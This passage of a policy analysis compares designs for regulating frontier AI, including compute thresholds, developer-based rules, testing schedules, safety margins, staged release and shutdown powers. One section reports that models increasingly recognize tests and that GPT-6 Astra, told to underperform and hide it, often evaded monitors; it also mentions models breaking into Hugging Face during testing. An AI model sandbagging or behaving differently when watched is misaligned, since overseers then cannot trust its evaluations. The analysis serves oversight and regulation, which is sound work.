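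A developer can avoid the threshold by training with less compute. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds reward this, while academics, start-ups and most Chinese companies already have to economize. With a lower threshold, a developer has to give up more compute to avoid it. The imagined developer would have to cut its compute by more than five-sixths to get below 10²⁵, and would probably lose more by doing so than by running the tests.

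If abilities grow smoothly, the regulator can also use tests of models just above the threshold to estimate roughly what models just below it can do. If an ability jumps, the design works as long as the jump happens above 10²⁵ FLOP and the tests cover that ability. It offers no protection against a jump below the threshold.

### Duties for the developer instead of the model

Ball later proposed a different approach with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. Their *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that duties should fall on the largest developers, identified for instance by their annual spending on AI research. Such a law can cover everything these companies do, including how they protect their training methods and how their staff use unreleased models.

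A regulator could also add up all the compute a company uses in a year. This would reduce the problem of distillation, because the total would include the compute for the large model whose answers the company used to train a small one. New York's law once covered distilled models directly, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

Companies could respond by moving research into a subsidiary or by recording it under another category in their accounts. SB 53 deals with the first problem by counting affiliates' revenue. Misclassification is harder to prevent, but auditors already check revenue and research spending for tax purposes and for investors, whereas few outsiders have experience auditing a training run.

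Rules for developers cope well with abrupt progress inside the companies they cover, because a company has duties even if the jump appears in a small or unreleased model. The rules don't cover a jump at a company too small to qualify. If progress is smooth, small companies will reach today's leading abilities later, which gives a regulator time to extend the rules. If compute needs halve every nine months, the fastest estimate cited earlier, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need about two and a half years to reach those abilities through better methods alone.

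The Carnegie Endowment notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only when both the developer and the model meet the law's conditions. This exempts small firms and small models from those requirements, but it also exempts a dangerous model if either the model or its developer doesn't meet the conditions.

Anthropic's proposal also has two conditions but sets them differently. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers that meet both of these:

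- They develop models that require more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Under SB 53, a company with rich investors but few customers can escape the heaviest duties. The spending alternative closes that gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies that would qualify.

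Once a company qualifies, some of its duties no longer depend on compute. Its risk report, due at least every six months, must discuss all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally, so it would cover a small distilled model. The company must also publish test results when it makes a covered model generally available, if that model is materially more capable than its earlier ones in any of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Comparing models area by area suits the imagined model, whose cyber ability would stand out even though its general ability would not.

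The proposal defines covered developers more precisely than covered models. Anthropic describes covered models as those with abilities strong enough to pose catastrophic risks, and gives no compute figure for them apart from the 10²⁵ operations in the test for developers. A legislature would have to decide whether the rules cover a dangerous model that a qualifying company trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under that figure. Anthropic also expects that a threshold based on abilities may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

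### Designation by demonstrated ability

A regulator could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, however little compute its training took. The EU can already designate models below its compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation wants the US Congress to go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by the abilities that matter for catastrophic risk.

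A definition based on what a model can do follows the danger more closely than the other designs. Suppose it covers any model that can take over a particular simulated company network without help. It would then include the imagined model and an equally dangerous one trained with a hundredth of the compute, but not a model trained with ten times the compute that lacks this skill.

But designation only works if someone tests the model. A developer that never checks its model for cyber skills has no result to report, so a rule that only penalizes bad results rewards companies for not testing. A company can also test carelessly, for example by giving the model too little time or no tools, and get a low score that it can defend as honest. Designation therefore works best when developers must test every model above a low compute threshold and the regulator can test any other model that worries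 it.

Designation also gives developers less certainty. A company can plan for its legal duties under a compute threshold when it sets its budget, but under designation it may learn only after months of training that its product needs stronger safeguards. The institutions needed for designation are also missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews OpenAI's proposal for regulating the industry, finds that the proposal describes measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors in much less detail than the rest, although everything else depends on them, and that most of them do not exist yet.

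If abilities grow smoothly, a regulator can designate models at a level somewhat below the point of danger, which leaves time to prepare. If abilities jump, the regulator can still designate a model before release, but only if someone tests the finished model for the ability in question. Without that test, the ability may first be discovered when someone uses it in an attack.

### Adjusting for better training methods

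A threshold set in *effective* compute would tighten automatically as training methods improve. Suppose California had defined its threshold as 10²⁶ operations using the training methods of September 2025, when it enacted SB 53. By December 2026, the imagined model's 6 × 10²⁵ operations would count as more than 10²⁶.

| Estimate of how fast methods improve | Multiplier after 15 months | Effective compute of the imagined model |
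|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to doubling compute every 9 months | 3.2 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Equivalent to doubling compute every 16 months | 1.9 | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |

The threshold covers the model on either estimate. But a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the threshold on the faster estimate and below it on the slower one, and its developer could reasonably go to court over the difference.

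A regulator could avoid that by publishing a single multiplier for the whole industry each year. Developers would then know before training whether the threshold applied to them, but the most efficient ones would be regulated too lightly, because their methods improve faster than the average. A separate multiplier for each company would be more accurate, but the regulator would need trade secrets to calculate it, and the company could choose the comparison that makes its methods look ordinary. No general multiplier would reflect an abrupt gain in one ability. For example, a new method might improve average performance by a factor of two but bring one dangerous ability within reach of a model ten times smaller.

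Training error is a more direct measure because it reflects both compute and better methods in pre-training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on training error and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but objected to basing a limit on training error.

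oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes the objections. Error after pre-training does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A developer can shift the figure by changing the training recipe or the format of the evaluation. And a limit on error would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to gain ability. Each company also measures error on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves.

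The first objection will probably become more important. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. A limit based on error would not count any of the compute used for reasoning training.

### Thresholds that move with the largest models

Another way to keep a threshold current is to define it relative to the largest training run so far. A law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a fairly steady number of models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, while a fixed threshold would cover more each year. A regulator with limited staff could plan for a steady number.

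A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would make it harder for developers to plan. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ and would cover the imagined model. If a rival then trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise to 10²⁶ and free the imagined model's developer from its duties, though the model would be just as good at breaking into networks. Companies also keep their compute totals secret, so the regulator would have to collect them in confidence and announce a threshold, perhaps once a year. A wealthy company could even raise the threshold for its other models by doing one very large and wasteful run.

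A relative threshold, which rises as the largest models grow, makes sense for finding new abilities. If progress is abrupt, a new jump is most likely to appear in the largest models, and a relative threshold keeps attention on them. It works badly for dangers that researchers have already found, because an older model can fall below the threshold and still be dangerous. In cybersecurity, the risk from an older model may fall because defenders have used newer models to fix the flaws it can exploit. No similar defence makes instructions for a biological weapon less dangerous as models improve. A regulator that used a relative threshold would need to keep covering older models with abilities known to be dangerous.

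### Combined benchmark scores

The research group Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts many tests on a single scale so that researchers can compare models over time. A law could use a score on such an index to decide which models to cover. The score would reflect capability gains from any source, including reinforcement learning, better data and distillation.

Kaplan's published figures show that training error can miss differences in ability. On Anthropic's version of the index, oaoage reports, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, although their error after pre-training was almost the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower error than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Under a limit based on training error, GPT-4.5 would have counted as the more advanced model.

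An index requires little extra work, since developers already run many of the tests. They might try to stay under a legal limit by testing with little computation or leaving out good results. But they also advertise high scores to win customers, which gives them a reason not to appear weak.

Every score is also uncertain. If the limit is 150 and a model scores 149, give or take 3, the regulator cannot be sure whether the model exceeds the limit. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a revision of the index that gives better-justified estimates of this uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A law could use these estimates to cover any model with, say, at least a one-in-five chance of exceeding the limit. The developer would then have a reason to run more tests when the result was close.

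The main weakness of a combined score is that it hides narrow abilities. In a simple average of 20 tests, a rise from 10% to 90% on a single cyber test adds only four points. When Ruan and colleagues analyzed public models, one general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, so a general index is a good guide to most abilities most of the time. But a model with strong cyber abilities could have an ordinary general score, and a limit meant for leading models would miss it. This will happen rarely if progress is smooth and broad, but if single abilities jump, it will happen in the cases that matter most, so a regulator would also need separate scores for cyber, biology and automated research.

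### Which designs cover the imagined model?

The figures for developer spending and the relative threshold in this table are the ones used above.

| Design | When the developer knows whether the rule applies | Does it cover the imagined model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10²⁶ | Before training | No |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ for reporting and testing | Before training | Yes, and the cyber results bring heavier duties |
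| Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Before training | Yes, whatever the model's compute |
| Anthropic's proposal | Before training, for the developer | Yes |
| Designation by demonstrated ability | After testing | Yes, if someone runs a good cyber test |
| 10²⁶ in effective compute | Before training, if the regulator publishes a multiplier | Yes, on either estimate |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | Depends on rivals | Only if the largest run used no more than 6 × 10²⁶ |
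| General benchmark index | After training | Probably not |
| Separate cyber score | After training | Yes |

Some of these answers would change if a start-up had trained the same model. Suppose the company earns $50 million a year and spends $300 million on research. Anthropic's proposal would no longer cover the company, and neither would a rule based on research spending, although a criminal could do just as much damage with the model. The 10²⁵ threshold and designation by ability would still cover the model.

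Exempting small firms altogether therefore reduces safety, but treating them like Google burdens them too heavily. A $1 million set of tests is a small expense for a start-up with a research budget of $300 million. Half-yearly risk reports, outside reviews and a full-time compliance staff would burden it much more than they would a company ten times its size. A legislature can address both problems by requiring every developer above 10²⁵ operations to test for a few dangerous abilities, and requiring the reports and reviews only for large developers and for any model that fails a test. The start-up in the example would then pay for the tests, and would take on the heavier duties only because its model turned out to be good at breaking into networks.

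## How often should models be tested, and with what safety margin?

A compute threshold determines which developers must test their models. Developers keep improving those models, so a rule must also specify when the next test is due and what score counts as a warning. That score should be lower for developers that test rarely, so that the warning comes earlier.

### The margin as a multiple of effective compute

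Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at some level of effective compute, D, and the alert threshold corresponds to a lower level, A. The safety margin M is the ratio D/A. It has to cover several things:

- A test may catch a model just below A. If the next test comes after effective compute has risen by a factor r, the model may have reached r × A before anyone sees the alert.
- The developer then needs L years to put safeguards in place. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it rises by a further gᴸ in that time.
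- A skilled user may get more out of the model than the testers did. If better technique is worth e times as much effective compute, the model performs for that user like one e times larger.

The safeguards will be ready in time if r × A × gᴸ × e is no more than D. The smallest sufficient margin is therefore

M = r × gᴸ × e

This calculation assumes a test at every fourfold rise, a lead time of three months and an elicitation gap of 3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example described earlier, in which growth is ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold if progress doubles. Multiplying the fourfold step, the elicitation gap and the growth over three months gives a margin of about 21 in the normal year and 36 in the fast one. A fourfold rise takes 7.6 months at the normal pace and 3.8 months at the doubled pace.

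| Change to the example | Margin at ninefold growth | Margin at 81-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 36 |
| Test at every doubling | 10 | 18 |
| Safeguards take a year | 108 | 972 |
| Safeguards already in place | 12 | 12 |
| Elicitation gap of 10 | 69 | 120 |

The most important factor is lead time, meaning how long a developer needs to build its safeguards. A developer that needs a year would have to see the warning in a model about a hundred times weaker than the dangerous one. Preparing safeguards in advance can therefore help more than testing frequently. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy looks small by comparison, because fourfold steps between tests left a factor of only 1.5 to cover both lead time and elicitation.

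Nobody knows what g will be next year, and it has not been constant. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. Rule-makers should use a high estimate, because an underestimate uses up the safety margin without anyone noticing.

### What a test shows at that distance

A margin of 21 helps only if a model 21 times short of danger scores above zero. Whether it does depends on how steeply the score rises. Suppose the score p follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

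log(p / (1 − p)) = k × log₁₀(C / D)

C is the model's effective compute, D is the effective compute at which it scores 50% (the score this example treats as dangerous), and k is the slope for each tenfold rise in compute. The table compares a gentle curve with a steep one.

| Distance from danger | Score, slope 2 | Score, slope 10 | Chance of any success on 100 tasks, slope 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
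| 36 times short | 4% | 0.00002% | 0.002% |
| 21 times short | 7% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| 6 times short | 17% | 0.04% | 4% |
| 4 times short | 23% | 0.2% | 22% |
| Half the dangerous level | 35% | 5% | 99% |

A test with 100 tasks will almost surely detect the ability in a model 21 times short of the danger level if the curve is gentle, and almost surely miss it if the curve is steep. On the steep curve, the test becomes reliable only when the model is within a factor of about 2.2 of that level. A single fourfold step can then take a model from solving 0.2% of the tasks to solving 50%. Both curves are smooth, but when tests are four times apart, the steep one is in effect abrupt.

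This also means that an alert threshold written as a score does not fix the safety margin. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a buffer that Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and raised the alert if the model passed half the tasks. A 10% score is short of danger by a factor of nearly 13 on the gentle curve but only 1.7 on the steep one. Evaluators can estimate the slope by running the same test on several older or smaller models. If all of those models score zero, the slope is unknown, and it is safer to assume that it is steep.

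### How large is the elicitation gap?

The value of e is the least certain part of the formula. In an early attempt to measure it, Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 answers to each math problem and a trained checker chose the best. This method beat a 175-billion-parameter version trained with more than 20 times as much compute. Most of the techniques they reviewed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning they required usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

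Davidson and colleagues were not very confident in the individual figures. They took them from published papers, and the researchers may have picked tests that made their technique look good. If larger models barely improve on a test, any technique that helps will look equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. The gains also overlap, so one can't simply multiply them together. A good test today already uses many of these techniques, so e covers only the gains from techniques the testers left out and from any discovered later.

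More recent studies measure the gap in percentage points. Many change the *scaffold*, the program around a model that organizes its work and gives it tools. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had AI models write scaffolds for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. The small model's average accuracy rose from 49% to 76% across 57 runs, and it did better in every run than it did without a scaffold. With the best scaffold, it outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 without one on all four benchmarks.

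Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as reading files and searching the web. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only about 5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks the strongest Anthropic model depended on it most. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the others.

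The formula uses a multiple of compute, so these results have to be converted. Starace cites an earlier measurement in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33% to 62% on a programming benchmark. On a curve with slope 2, that gain is equivalent to using about four times as much compute, and so is the gain from 49% to 76%. A value of 3 is therefore reasonable for a careful test but too low for a careless one. On a curve with slope 10, the same gains are equivalent to only 1.3 times as much compute. But if better elicitation were equivalent to three times as much compute on that steeper curve, a model that scored 0.8% for its testers would reach 50% for a skilled user.

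Testers also limit how long a model may work, usually with a token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares typical budgets with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
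| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied a lot between models. The cybersecurity results are more worrying for a regulator. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the study did not find their maximum performance. Newer models also made better use of large token budgets. An evaluator who keeps the same small token budget every year will therefore underestimate progress, and the elicitation gap will widen even though the test looks the same.

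Other studies found smaller effects. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that spending more raised success on Cybench, though unevenly, and did not meaningfully improve results on defensive work. A spending cap can also change which model looks strongest. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), more than half of Claude Opus 4.5's runs hit the cost limit and stopped early. The model did poorly with a small budget but outperformed all the others with a sufficient one.

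*Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A regulator can therefore ask developers to report scores at several budgets, along with the scaffold, tools and number of attempts. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer should use a larger value of e.

### What a hundred failures prove

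If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below roughly 3%, because a model with a 3% success rate would fail every time with a probability of about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives this upper limit approximately, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

Even at a 3% success rate, someone who can retry freely has about an even chance of succeeding within 23 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would try. One hundred attempts at a single task reveal little about other tasks, and if they all use the same bad prompt, they may all fail for the same reason.

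Repeated tests of a finished model measure only that model, because luck can decide whether a training run learns a skill. Suppose 30% of training runs at a given size learn a dangerous skill. A developer could train five models, find the skill in none of them (a 17% chance), and still face a 30% risk with the sixth. It is unclear how much luck matters for large models, but as a precaution, a developer that retrains a model should test it again, even if it used no more compute than before.

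### Getting an earlier signal

Running more attempts gives only modestly earlier warning. On the steep curve, 100 attempts reliably detect a model that is 2.2 times short of danger, and 10,000 attempts extend this to about 6.5 times. Changing what the test measures is usually better.

Testing the parts of a task separately can turn a steep curve into a gentle one. If an attack has nine stages and the model's success at each stage follows the curve with slope 2, the model has to pass each stage about 93% of the time to complete the whole attack half the time. When it is 21 times short of that point, it passes each stage 47% of the time but completes the whole attack in only 0.12% of attempts. A hundred attempts at the whole attack would probably all fail. If the model instead started at each stage with the earlier ones already done, it would succeed about 47 times in every 100. *CT0* (2026)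 uses a version of Cybench built this way, with 40 challenges divided into 171 ordered subtasks. The method fails if the model lacks a skill that nobody thought to test, such as deciding which stage to try next.

Partial credit, like the milestone scores described earlier, works on the same principle without restarting the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress on each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. But partial credit can't measure further improvement once a model earns the maximum score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, perhaps partly because it had seen some of the flaws in training, so OpenAI built another version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

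Evaluators can also fine-tune a copy of the model on the dangerous task, or test a copy that does not refuse dangerous requests. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, fine-tuning made exam skills appear with up to 4.3 times less compute. If it brought a dangerous ability forward by a factor of 4, then 10,000 attempts with the fine-tuned copy would detect the ability in a model with 26 times less compute than a dangerous one, even on the steep curve. That is just enough for the margin of 21. This approach requires automatic grading, tight security for the copy and a shift as large as in the best exam results, so it will work for few dangerous abilities.

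Testing during training shortens the interval between tests. Compute accumulates steadily over a run, so it quadruples between the 25% mark and the end. A developer that tests copies saved at 25% and 50% of the run, as well as the finished model, tests after each doubling of compute instead of after a fourfold rise. Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that their small models did not lose an ability once they had gained it. If this holds for large models, any check after an ability appears will find it. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model can also search the saved copies to find when it appeared, halving the range with each test. With 154 copies, as in that study, this takes about eight tests.

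### Models that recognize a test

Testing schedules and safety margins both assume that a model shows its full abilities in tests. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaves differently in tests could make any margin useless.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each developer's family, the newest model did best. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Models' written reasoning gives a rough idea of how often they do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80%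 by the end. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a figure of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. These figures are minimums, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. A testing rule should not count an inconclusive result, such as this one, as a pass.

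Deliberate underperformance is a harder problem. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests and hide it, and the company's monitors often missed it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably. Because the model was following instructions, the result is not evidence that it would do this unprompted. But a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence than statistics alone would indicate.

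A larger margin will not solve the problem of a model that hides an ability, because the elicitation gap for such a model has no upper limit. Evaluators can look for inconsistent results, such as a model doing worse on easy tasks than on hard ones, or worse than a copy saved earlier in training. They can also compare test scores with what the model does in ordinary work. If it finds serious flaws in its developer's software but fails a simple hacking test, they should investigate further. Fine-tuning on correct answers should also make an ability harder to hide.

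### When the next test is due

Any single trigger has a gap. If a rule requires only a test every six months, the ninefold rise between tests at the doubled pace would push the margin in the example from 36 to 81. A fourfold trigger alone avoids this but misses improvements that its measure of compute does not capture. A rule can combine several triggers and apply whichever comes first:

- a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last full test, or a twofold rise if the safeguards are not ready;
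- a fixed period, such as six months;
- a clear jump on cheap automated tests, or a new tool or technique that makes existing models much better;
- the first use of a new model, inside the company or outside it.

The six-month time limit would trigger the test at the normal pace, but at double that pace the fourfold rise would trigger it after 3.8 months.

The last trigger does the most to protect against a steep curve. A developer that tests each model before anyone uses it, and holds it back until the safeguards are ready, no longer has to predict what the next model will do. The formula no longer includes the interval between tests or the lead time, so the margin only has to cover the elicitation gap. In the example, the margin falls from 21 to 3. On the steep curve, a model that a skilled user could bring to the danger point would score 0.8% in the test. About 355 attempts would give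 a 95% chance of at least one success, which is practical for tests that a computer can grade.

This depends on testing before internal use as well as before release. OpenAI now requires new models of this kind to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and it restricts that use at first. Even a test before first use comes too late to prevent harm during training or the test itself, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

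### Costs and false alarms

Frequent testing takes skilled people's time as well as money. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for just two models. Automatically built scaffolds may reduce this work. Until they do, it makes sense to run quick tests often and save the thorough ones for the triggers above.

An evaluator also has to decide when to stop increasing the token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* treats a score curve as nearly flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. Evaluators could use that as a stopping rule, except when the curve is flat at zero, because the model may either lack the ability or need a different scaffold.

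Lowering the alert threshold makes the test miss fewer models that are approaching danger, but it also causes more false alarms. On the gentle curve, a model 21 times short of danger gets about 7 of 100 tasks right on average. If the alert requires seven successes, the test will miss such a model about half the time by chance. If it requires three, the test will catch the model 97% of the time. But the lower threshold also sets off the alert for 27% of models that are 100 times short of danger, and at the normal pace their developers would be preparing almost nine months too soon. Running more tests also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

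A model's score can depend heavily on how its refusals are counted. On a 60-question test of practical biology knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%, but this assumes the model knew every answer it withheld. Leaving out the refused questions, as the nonprofit SecureBio does in its own tests, gives about 86%. Testing a copy that does not refuse avoids the guesswork. OpenAI found the model above the warning level on three of four such tests and treated it as highly capable in biology as a precaution, although the company thought two of those tests might have become too easy to be informative.

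As with compute thresholds, a low alert threshold is easier to defend if crossing it only leads to more testing. In the example above, repeating the test with 1,000 tasks would separate the two models almost perfectly, since one would get about 67 right and the other about 18. The developer has to include the retesting time in the lead time, so a month of retesting adds 20% to the necessary margin at the normal pace and 44% at the doubled pace, unless the developer starts preparing the safeguards while the larger test is running.

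## What protects against a jump that no test foresaw?

A company that tests every model before anyone uses it can still miss an ability nobody thought to test. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. Some protection therefore has to be in place before anyone knows which new ability a model has. Maintaining it takes resources every year, including years without a jump.

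### Safeguards and security before training ends

A model gains ability throughout a training run that may last months. If the developer waits for the final test results before securing the model's weights, a thief may already have copied them, and no later safeguard will affect the stolen copy. The developer can instead protect the run from the start as if the model will turn out to be dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law requiring leading developers to "maintain a robust security program".

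General protections are the most useful against an unforeseen jump because they don't depend on which ability appears. Tightly controlling access to the model's weights and keeping records of who used it help against both cyberattacks and biological weapons. A filter that blocks questions about biological viruses does nothing if the unexpected ability is hacking into banks.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anyone who stole the model could gain that ability, which is a good reason to secure models early. The report doesn't show how well early security works, though, and direct evidence is hard to get because prevented thefts leave little trace.

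If progress is smooth, the developer pays for these protections sooner than necessary. Suppose they cost $10 million a month and the developer installs them six months too soon, spending an extra $60 million. If they would prevent half the damage from a $5 billion disaster, installing them early is worth the money when the chance of such a disaster in those six months is above 2.4%.

### Releasing a model in stages

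A developer can release a new model in stages, first to a few staff, then to a small group of customers, and then to everyone. Suppose the model does something dangerous in one request out of 100,000, and no test has revealed this. If the first group sends 10,000 requests a day, the behavior has a 95% chance of appearing within 30 days, and would appear three times on average. After a full release, with 100 million requests a day, it would appear about 1,000 times on the first day.

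Staged release is better at revealing accidents than misuse. Trusted customers rarely try to build weapons, so a month without incidents among them reveals little about what a criminal could do with the model. The first group can also miss very rare behavior. If the model misbehaved in one request out of a million, the group would have only a 26% chance of seeing it.

The stages have to begin inside the company, because a model that writes code for its developer can do damage long before any customer sees it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed mandatory risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

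If progress is smooth, a 30-day stage delays each model's benefits by a month and usually reveals nothing. The company may also lose customers to a rival that releases at once, which is an argument for requiring the stages by law.

### Incident reports and liability

Once an unforeseen ability has harmed someone, an incident report can help prevent it from harming others. If several companies are training similar models, the others can learn from one company's report what to test for. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the EU's reporting duty as particularly valuable against "unknown unknowns", cases in which a model may be dangerous but regulators have no meaningful information about it.

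Countries can also share incident reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China. If progress is smooth, reporting is the least burdensome of these protections, since a company with no incidents has little to report. Its value depends on how an incident is defined. California's law, for example, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

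Liability also works without a list of dangerous abilities. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and one Republican in the US House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to guard against abilities it hasn't imagined. But the incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the company is worth, since a company worth $2 billion can lose no more than that, even if it causes a $100 billion disaster.

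### Power to block or shut down a model

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main control | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
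| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before release | Independent organizations |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |

Approval before release is the strictest of these controls, but it relies on tests, so a model with an untested ability could still be approved. An emergency order can stop the model afterward. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue such orders almost immediately. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

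California's November 2026 report recommends a similar power for the state. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California. This would go further than the July 2025 version of SB 53. The California Assembly explained that the bill's shutdown provision then required only disclosure, while the earlier SB 1047 would have required developers to maintain the technical ability to shut a model down. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

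A power to shut down models helps against an unforeseen ability only if officials can use it before they fully understand the danger. A confidential draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress would have made such early action difficult. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If no test had revealed an ability, officials would struggle to show that the harm was foreseeable before it began.

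Anthropic promised to revise its leaked AI safety bill after safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Amodei had taken a tougher line in June, writing that the release of models should be "blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Under that rule, the developer would have to show that its model was safe. In November he proposed a power to block models that present an unacceptable risk, with a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them.

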